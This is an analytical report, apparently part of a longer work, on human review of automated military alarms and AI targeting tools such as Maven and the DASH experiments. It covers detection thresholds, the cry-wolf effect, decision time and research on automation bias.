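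Real detectors are often worse than this one. Knocton and colleagues gave their simulated mine-hunting software a *d′* of 2.0. A detector that weak would have to flag 36% of the harmless events in the example, about 3,600 a day, to catch 95% of the attacks. Real scores also rarely follow neat bell curves, especially at the extremes. A developer needs recordings of many tens of thousands of harmless events, made in the system's operating conditions, to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

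The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. People won't run for shelter 245 times a day, even if each run seems sensible on its own, so a threshold that is best for a single event can be useless over a week.

### Adding a reviewer

In the advisory design, a person reviews each of the roughly 110 daily alarms before anything happens. Suppose the reviewer judges independently, so that the machine's mistakes do not make the reviewer's mistakes more likely. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, 8.6 true and 10 false alarms remain. A reviewer who relies on the machine's judgment might confirm 99% of the true alarms and 80% of the false ones, which leaves 9.4 true and 80 false.

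Engineers can also reduce false alarms without a reviewer by raising the machine's threshold. The table compares both methods, again assuming bell-shaped scores.

| Arrangement | Attacks acted on (of 10) | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 9.5 | 100 |
| Machine with independent reviewer | 8.6 | 10 |
| Machine alone, much stricter threshold | 8.1 | 10 |
| Machine with reviewer who leans on it | 9.4 | 80 |
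| Machine alone, slightly stricter threshold | 9.4 | 80 |

A small change in the threshold would achieve as much as the reviewer who relies on the machine. The independent reviewer catches only about three more attacks a week than a stricter threshold would.

Every two days, the machine alone misses one attack, while the system with the independent reviewer misses about three. The reviewer also removes 90 false alarms a day, or about 95 for each additional miss. This trade is bad for the siren if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, but excellent for the missile if the two errors are equally harmful. Even with the reviewer, slightly more than half of the confirmed alarms are false. A second independent reviewer with the same skill would leave 7.7 true alarms and one false alarm a day, but the system would miss even more attacks.

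These calculations assume that the operator's errors are independent of the software's, which is hard to achieve when both examine the same material. A flash of sunlight that the software classifies as a mortar shot may look like one to the operator too. The software also passes on only the 1% of harmless events that look most like attacks, so an operator who rejects 90% of ordinary harmless clips may reject far fewer of these. A telephone call to the quarry is a better check because the software has no access to the blasting schedule.

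*The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) tested this directly. People watched for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. Some saw the same information as the alarm, some partly different information and some entirely separate information. The more the information overlapped, the worse the person and alarm together distinguished abnormal states from normal ones, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the overlapping conditions were probably closer to real work.

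A reviewer can judge independently and still use the alarm as evidence that changes the base rate. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes an ideal reviewer who applies the threshold rule with one base rate after an alarm and another when there is no alarm. In the example, 0.1% of all events are attacks, but 9% of flagged events are. If both errors are equally serious, the reviewer should require a likelihood ratio from the clip of about 10 for a flagged event, instead of 999, and nearly 20,000 for an unflagged one. A reviewer goes wrong by counting the machine's output twice, for instance by seeing a mortar in a blurred clip because it is labeled "mortar".

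A reviewer who often disagrees with the machine is not necessarily less able. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models autonomous weapons and allows person and machine to differ both in how well they distinguish targets and in how much evidence they require. A cautious officer may distinguish targets as well as the software does but require more evidence before firing.

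### How much two detectors can gain

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a person can gain from a yes-or-no alarm, assuming that the person and the alarm have independent information and that the person combines it perfectly. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. If each has a *d′* of 1, together they reach about 1.3. If the person has a *d′* of 1 and the alarm has 0.5, they reach only 1.08. If the alarm has a *d′* of 2, they reach 2.06, so the same person adds almost nothing.

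Part of the loss occurs because a yes-or-no alarm discards the machine's score, so an event just above the threshold looks the same to the operator as one far above it. If the machine passed on its full evidence, two detectors that each have a *d′* of 1 could reach a combined *d′* of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) contains a similar model, in which human and automated checks add to each other's precision. This addition is valid only because the model treats the two checks as independent evidence.

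People rarely combine the evidence perfectly. From earlier experiments, Meyer and Kuchar conclude that people give too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones. The better detector alone, whether the operator or the warning system, may therefore outperform the two together. But Meyer and Kuchar warn that their analysis leaves out workload and other uses of an alarm, such as helping an operator keep track of the wider situation.

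The mine experiment by Knocton and colleagues shows how small the gain can be in practice. Seventy people, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without help, and the software was right 83% of the time. According to a formula that Meyer and Kuchar fitted to their calculations, two detectors of this quality with independent errors could together reach about 90%. With the software's help, people were right 81% of the time when it raised few false alarms and 82% when it raised many. When it raised many, they were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects than without it. Half of the images contained a mine, far more than in any real sweep of the seabed. The people and the software also examined the same images, so their errors were probably not independent.

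### A threshold for the machine or for the pair

In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Robert Sorkin and David Woods had already modelled an automatic monitor and its operator as two detectors in series, watching partly correlated, noisy channels. The monitor raises an alarm, and the operator then examines the data and confirms or rejects it. Sorkin and Woods found that the threshold usually chosen, which is the best one for the monitor alone, is not the best one for the pair. The best threshold for the pair depends on how the operator monitors, and therefore on the operator's workload.

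In the example, having a reviewer who can reject false alarms may justify lowering the machine's threshold, because the reviewer never sees the attacks the machine misses. If the machine caught 99% of attacks, the independent reviewer would confirm 8.9 of the ten instead of 8.6, along with 50 false alarms instead of 10. But the reviewer would have about 510 clips to check each day instead of 110, which at a minute each would take eight and a half hours instead of less than two. A reviewer who hurries may no longer confirm 90% of the true alarms, and the gain of 0.3 attacks a day would disappear if that figure fell to 86%.

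An automatic siren and an advisory display may therefore need different thresholds, even if they run the same software and each kind of error has the same consequences in both. If a commander switches a system from advice to automatic action without changing the threshold, the system will act on false alarms that the reviewer used to reject. Adding a reviewer at the same threshold will cause the system to miss more attacks.

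### What frequent false alarms do to operators

An operator who sees 100 false alarms a day learns that most alarms are false. Researchers call the resulting neglect of alarms the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students who worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when 25% were true, they responded to roughly 25%.

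Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. In the example, a siren operator who matched would respond to 9% of the alarms and so act on fewer than one of the ten daily attacks on average.

People also respond more slowly when false alarms are common. Getty and colleagues gave participants bonuses for responding quickly to warnings and for accuracy in another task. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true, but most responses were slow when few were. In effect, they added their own threshold to the machine's. These strategies were close to optimal given the rewards, so slow responses are not always a failure of attention or discipline.

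Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) provide the most detailed evidence, from four experiments with 256 people, in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and did mental arithmetic while an alarm reported faulty containers. The alarm caught 80% of the faults and wrongly flagged 40% of the good containers. The experimenters kept these rates constant and changed only how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. People behaved very differently with the same alarm depending on this base rate of faults.

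In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, most people responded to nearly all of them. When only 10% were true, close to the share in the 10,000-event example, people responded to about 16% of alarms in the second half of the session. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Ignoring alarms maximised their number of correct decisions because the experiment penalised missed events and responses to false alarms equally, but it would be disastrous on a base where a miss gets people killed.

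Low-quality alarms do not always make people less responsive. In the mine experiment, participants who did not know the software's false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more false alarms. Participants who knew the rate kept a steady standard for reporting mines and trusted the software more. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that some driving-simulator studies found lower compliance as false alarms increased, while others found similar compliance despite different false-alarm rates.

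Some of this variation may come from mixing two responses. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, acting when a warning appears, from reliance, refraining from action while there is no warning. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and misses should mainly weaken reliance. A guard who has learned to ignore the siren may still count on its silence and stop watching the hillside, and so overlook both the attacks the system reports and those it fails to detect. Manzey and colleagues found that the two responses varied largely separately, though they cite other experiments in which false alarms weakened both.

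A quick way to check alarms reduces the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants could verify an alarm in about eight seconds. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them, nobody ignored nearly all of them, and 98% of decisions after alarms were correct. Checking left less time for the arithmetic task, where output fell from about 75 correct orders to 61 in the conditions with mostly unreliable alarms. Making the check almost twice as long changed little, but adding a third task brought the effect back. Three of the twelve people with the least reliable alarms then ignored more than 90% of them. The participants were students working for points in short sessions, so the experiments are better evidence that workload affects how people respond to alarms than of how many alarms a gun crew would ignore.

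Another remedy is to show how likely an alarm is to be true. *Robert Daniel Sorkin* (2019), an obituary in Acoustics Today, credits Sorkin with the idea that people switch alarms off because their thresholds produce too many false ones, and with the "likelihood alarm" as a response. This kind of alarm has more than one level of warning. In the example, a red warning with a strict threshold could cover 8.1 attacks and 10 false alarms a day, and an amber warning could cover another 1.4 attacks and 90 false alarms. An operator could then respond to every red warning immediately and check amber ones when time allowed.

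Manzey and colleagues see little reason to ask for operators' approval if the operators cannot check whether an alarm is true. When more than half of the alarms are true, people respond to nearly all of them anyway, so designers might as well automate the response. When most alarms are false but a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, the researchers recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already have such orders for warnings of a collision with another aircraft.

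## How much time is left for a person

In the plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an eight-second check kept people responding to unreliable alarms. Such a check helps only an operator who has eight seconds. Staff planning to bomb a bridge may have weeks, and a ship's crew may have half a minute to judge an incoming missile, but a vehicle's crew has no time to judge a rocket-propelled grenade.

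### The decision window

The decision window is the time left for a person to judge after the machine's processing and the response itself have taken their share. For an object that approaches at a steady speed,

decision window = (first detection distance − last useful response distance) / speed − machine processing time − response time

The last useful response distance is the shortest distance at which stopping the object still helps. The response time runs from the order until the response takes effect, so it includes an interceptor's launch and flight.

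Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the crew must stop it before it comes within 2 kilometres. The missile covers those 18 kilometres in 60 seconds. If the software needs 5 seconds to track and classify it and the ship's response takes 20 seconds, 35 seconds remain. An operator who takes eight seconds to look at the display and respond, like the one at the siren, has 27 seconds left, perhaps enough to check whether an airliner is due on that path. But if five missiles arrive together, the same operator, at eight seconds each, has time to judge only four.

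As missile speed increases, the window shrinks faster than the flight time, because processing and response take just as long for a fast missile as for a slow one. At 600 metres per second, the flight time halves to 30 seconds, but the window falls from 35 seconds to 5. Late detection also shortens the window. A missile that skims the sea stays below the radar's horizon for most of its flight, and if the radar first detects it at 9.5 kilometres, the crew has no time left. If the missile's score passes a strict threshold only at 14 kilometres, the window is 15 seconds. A designer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms therefore also leaves the crew less time to check each alarm.

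Now suppose that someone fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a vehicle from 100 metres away, also at 300 metres per second, and that the vehicle's defences must stop it at least 10 metres away. The grenade covers the 90 metres in 0.3 seconds. Processing and response take 0.1 seconds each, which leaves the crew 0.1 seconds. A person needs about 0.2 seconds just to press a button when an expected light comes on. Even if processing took no time, the crew would have only 0.2 seconds. To give them two seconds, the attacker would have to fire from 670 metres, beyond the usual effective range of such weapons. The crew must therefore make their decision earlier, when they switch the system on for a particular street and hour.

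If the operator does not respond in time, a system that requires approval will not fire at the missile, while a system that fires unless vetoed will. When the time available is short, the choice between these designs may determine the outcome more often than the operator does.

### When planners set the pace

When a target is stationary, such as a bridge, the time available to check it depends on how many targets commanders want to strike, how soon, and how many people they assign to check them.

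According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure applies to one reviewer who takes the targets in turn and never rests. Ten reviewers working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each target, and fifty would have 72 minutes, though twelve-hour shifts would double the number of people needed. Extra reviewers would not add time against a single missile, because they would all be looking at it during the same 35 seconds.

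More staff does not make every step of a review easier. If one commander must approve all 1,000 strikes, that commander has 86 seconds for each, however many analysts and lawyers prepared the files. The questions also differ in difficulty. In British doctrine, according to the essay, a legal adviser answers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser answers whether to carry it out. In the essay's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is secretly discussing a ceasefire and is about to leave a known address. Killing him might be lawful but could still wreck the talks. Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a building is still a barracks, but it is very little time to decide whether to kill that commander.

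The figure of 86 seconds is a rate of strikes, however, not a measured review time. Staff can examine a fixed target weeks before a war and only confirm it on the day of the strike. But places change, so a reviewer with plenty of time may still approve the wrong building if the file is old. According to press reports cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), outdated intelligence was one cause of the American strike on a school in Minab.

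### What the Air Force experiments measured

The best public measurements of how software affects decision time come from the US Air Force. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas that began in April 2025. Software developers work beside battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces in combat, and write tools for one step of the battle managers' job. The battle managers then use the tools in a simulated battle.

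*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the first experiment, participants worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then similar scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been, and the software made about as many errors as people did. Practice may explain part of the gain, because participants used their existing tools first. The results come from an initial analysis, and Henley writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved.

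The second experiment concerned choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, about as accurately as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem, so an officer in a hurry depends on the software's ranking.

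Other accounts of the same experiment give inconsistent figures. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that the algorithm took roughly eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. In Collins's (2026) *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, spoke of recommendations "16-fold faster". The two officers may have been referring to different measurements, such as the software's running time and the time the whole team took to decide.

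The general added that not all of the software's options were viable. One kind of mistake was choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. In another case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, although one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. An operator also needs time to find the bad options. If the software offers ten options in eight seconds and the operator spends 30 seconds checking each, the decision takes just over five minutes. That is still a valuable gain over 16 minutes, but it makes the decision about three times as fast rather than 120 times.

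In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators drew up complete plans of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. This is the software's strongest result in the series, but it compares the best tool with typical people. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually. Weather led to the bad weapon choice in the second experiment, so the 97% is an unreliable guide to performance in real weather.

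A larger experiment in May 2026 joined three tools in sequence to identify possible targets, match them with weapons or other capabilities, and generate plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now complete five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way. Errors also accumulate when each tool works from the previous tool's output.

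The experiments provide good evidence for giving battle managers such software but much less evidence about whether to let it act alone, because people still made the final decisions and the reported mistakes were of a kind that an experienced officer could catch.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Another much-quoted gain is a smaller staff. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven Smart System during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in these exercises matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

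Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the work and attended one development exercise in June 2023. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system. The team withheld operational details because the system is in service, and did not explain how anyone measured performance. The exercises ranged from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets, which are not hidden among civilians as real targets can be.

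Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, which suggests that the savings came from faster gathering. If software cut gathering time by nine-tenths, 100 hours of work would take 12.7 hours, still including three hours of analysis. On Cukor's figures, then, a staff could work about eight times as fast without losing any time for judgment.

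The same figures imply that the work would go only about 33 times as fast even if gathering took no time, whereas going from 2,000 people to 20 is a hundredfold reduction. Either the small cell also spent less human time on analysis, or the large one did work that the comparison leaves out. Both numbers are rough, but the difference is a reason to ask which hours of human work were cut. Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

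### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. Maven combined sensor data, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated attack plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

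The most formal evidence is a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that Maven enabled American forces to fire "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the document is authentic. The declaration calls for some caution because, according to Gungor (2026) in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, Stanley was defending a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI against a lawsuit over its gas turbines, and he credited xAI's Grok model with greatly increased efficiency. Gungor also cites a Washington Post report from March that the Pentagon used a different model, Anthropic's Claude, with Maven to plan the attacks. The oath makes the number of strikes more credible but does not establish how many depended on either model.

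After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* gives the administration's total of 11,000 targets by the war's 32nd day, while O'Connor gives 13,000 at one month. Both totals average out to a daily rate within the CSIS range.

The table converts these rates, and the Army's goal, into the average time available if reviewers worked around the clock and had checked nothing beforehand.

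| Pace | One reviewer | Ten reviewers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 300 targets a day | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

Sources disagree about how long people spent reviewing each target. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer, writes in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders decide, as Army doctrine requires. He says people are mistaken to think that strikes receive approval in seconds without meaningful review. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". Neither man says how many people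 review a target or how many minutes they spend on it. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, declined to comment on the system's performance in the war.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war. In 2026, he said, one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, these figures mean that human work per target fell more than a thousandfold, and that a planner working twelve hours a day would have had five minutes for each target. The claim is weak evidence of speed because Sankar's company sells the system and he did not specify which parts of the work he was counting. He also presented the figures as an achievement, which suggests that those five minutes were not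 the only human check.

### Does speed compel automation?

The grenade's distance and speed leave no crew enough time to respond, so the defences must respond automatically or not at all. This case supports the common argument that war has become too fast for people and machines must make the decisions. But it justifies only a shot at an object already flying towards the vehicle, not at whoever launched it. The War on the Rocks essay likewise treats automated air defence as a precedent within a "narrow envelope", where people set the parameters in advance. The argument also does not apply to the single missile that leaves 35 seconds for a decision, although it would be stronger if the missile flew twice as fast or came with ten others.

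A rival's speed is a weaker reason. Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that American forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace human decision-makers with AI. Even if he is right, anyone arguing that the United States must do the same would also have to show that human decisions are what slows American forces down, and that the minutes saved outweigh the mistakes a person would have caught.

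Suppose it takes an hour to find a target, five minutes to review it and 40 minutes for an aircraft to arrive, or 105 minutes in all. Software that finds the target in five minutes cuts the total to 50. Removing the reviewer as well saves only five more minutes and eliminates the only check. But if an enemy gun fires and drives away within three minutes, a five-minute review guarantees a miss. The gun's movement sets a physical deadline, much as the missile's flight does.

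The War on the Rocks essay accepts that Western forces must match their rivals' capabilities, but argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains public consent for military operations. It proposes using AI for oversight too, for example to check each recommended strike against legal and strategic criteria. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

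Commanders choose how many targets to strike per day. They can have good reasons for a concentrated first attack, since air defences and leaders may disperse once the bombing starts. But fixed targets that must be hit together can be reviewed over a longer period beforehand, and planners who run short of time can start earlier, assign more reviewers or strike fewer targets. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. This suggests that for many fixed targets a few more days of checking would have done little harm to the campaign, though it does not prove that a slower campaign would have gone better. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

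### The cost of delay

Military officers reply that delays also lead to deaths. Fecteau writes that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off before American forces could strike them. A launcher that escapes can fire again. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, says an AI tool "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

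A fair comparison has to count the harm caused by waiting, just as it counts a missed attack. But that harm is often a reason to speed up the work before the decision and leave the decision itself to a person. Imagine a launcher that stays in place for 15 minutes after firing, and a weapon that takes six minutes to reach it. If analysts need ten minutes to locate the launcher, it will be gone before the weapon arrives, even if the commander approves the strike at once. If software locates it in one minute, the commander has eight minutes to decide.

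The commander must still choose how much of the eight minutes to use. Suppose one more minute of review for each of 100 suspected launchers would let four real launchers escape and prevent one strike on a civilian lorry. The extra minute is worthwhile only if the commander considers the wrong strike more than four times as bad as one escape. The first minute of checking probably catches the most obvious mistakes, so each further minute is likely to prevent fewer mistakes.

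No published figures for Maven allow this calculation. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing such harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of operations involving AI.

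## What people do with a machine's advice

Extra review time helps only if the reviewer catches the machine's mistakes. A reviewer can fail by following wrong advice, missing something the machine did not report, or rejecting correct advice. Researchers have studied these errors in experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students and members of the public, and occasionally with pilots or military cadets.

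### People without a machine

People who watch for rare events get worse at it quickly. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. In his laboratory, people watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

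People are also more likely to miss what they don't expect to see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. For a guard at a quiet base, real threats are at least that rare. Lack of sleep also causes brief lapses in which a person doesn't respond at all, and stress tends to narrow attention to whatever seems most urgent.

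Software does not tire or grow used to seeing nothing, so its advantage over people is greatest late in a long, uneventful watch. Most experiments on machine advice use rested volunteers in sessions of about an hour or less, so they may overstate how well an unaided sentry would perform at four in the morning.

### Following the machine and missing what it misses

Researchers divide automation bias into commission errors, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not report it.

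People with an automated aid sometimes miss events it fails to announce, and sometimes follow its wrong instructions. Most later work traces the evidence for both errors to *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with the same design and error rates. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were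 always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82% on average when it was 94%.

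The experiment also gives a reason to use such aids. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. Those with the aid got about 11 more right among the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer among the 12 where it failed. They would have been better off without it only if an error caused by its failures was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That may well be true at a military base, because software is most likely to fail on an unfamiliar kind of attack.

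Experienced professionals also follow wrong advice from machines. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulator study in which nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Even very experienced radiologists read mammograms less accurately when software gives them a wrong assessment.

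People follow a machine's wrong advice in several ways. Some do not check any other source. Some check the gauges but decide that the computer is more reliable, and others look at the contradictory gauge without taking in what it shows. Making the gauges easier to find would help only the first group.

Operators' own accounts are a poor way to find out how they used a machine's advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An operator may therefore sincerely report having checked the picture without having done so.

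Reliable machines make people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A better machine can still leave fewer errors in total. Suppose software is wrong in 10% of cases and people catch 60% of its mistakes, so that 4% of cases end in error. If improved software is wrong in 2% of cases and people catch only 20% of its mistakes, 1.6% end in error. But people now prevent errors in only 0.4% of cases, down from 6%, so a commander would be mistaken to count on the operator as the main safeguard.

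### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a machine's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988. They say the crew had dismissed the correct identification of the plane by the ship's system.

In some tasks a person should not intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the US Navy launches F/A-18 fighters by catapult from aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the best angle for the climb and manual corrections make a crash more likely. They still monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

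To identify mistakes in how people use a machine's advice, researchers need to know whether the advice was right and what the person would have done without it, because frequent agreement or disagreement is not a mistake in itself. In the two largest experiments with a military task, people therefore gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

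Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

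People with the least background in AI changed their answers after an algorithm's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are small, and the statistical models explained about 2% or less of the variation in behaviour, so an operator's background in AI is a weak predictor of what they will do.

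Changing an answer after seeing a machine's advice may improve it. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, changes were right about 50% of the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them judge which advice to take.

In five practice rounds without time pressure, the participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to accept help. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

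Participants did not consistently favour machines. They changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when the instructions said testing was still under way. Part of what researchers record as automation bias in such experiments may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

### Cadets and the public

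In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets training to become Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers only the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave the advice. In these rounds, participants could check the advice against three visible features of the aircraft.

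| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in unaided practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Correct advice rejected, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

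The two sets of rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The lower rates are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, including those in which the advice was right. The regression used only rounds with wrong advice, 870 across both groups. About half of the advice was wrong, so the regression's rates are roughly twice as high. The regression also adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards it. Its 95% confidence intervals are 15.0–21.3% for the public and 4.4–12.1% for the cadets, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups.

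The higher rates are closer to what a commander would want to know, but they probably still understate the danger, because wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right. Suppose half the advice was wrong and people's first answers were right as often as in practice. The public would then have started with a correct answer in about 414 of the rounds with wrong advice and abandoned it in 143, or 35%. The cadets would have started with about 199 correct answers and abandoned 20, or 10%. On this rough estimate, the cadets' advantage is larger than in the published rates.

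The figures for rejected advice are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer seems to count as rejecting correct advice. The totals also suggest this problem. If half of the advice was right, both groups "rejected" about 90% of the correct advice, although most of the cadets' first answers were probably right.

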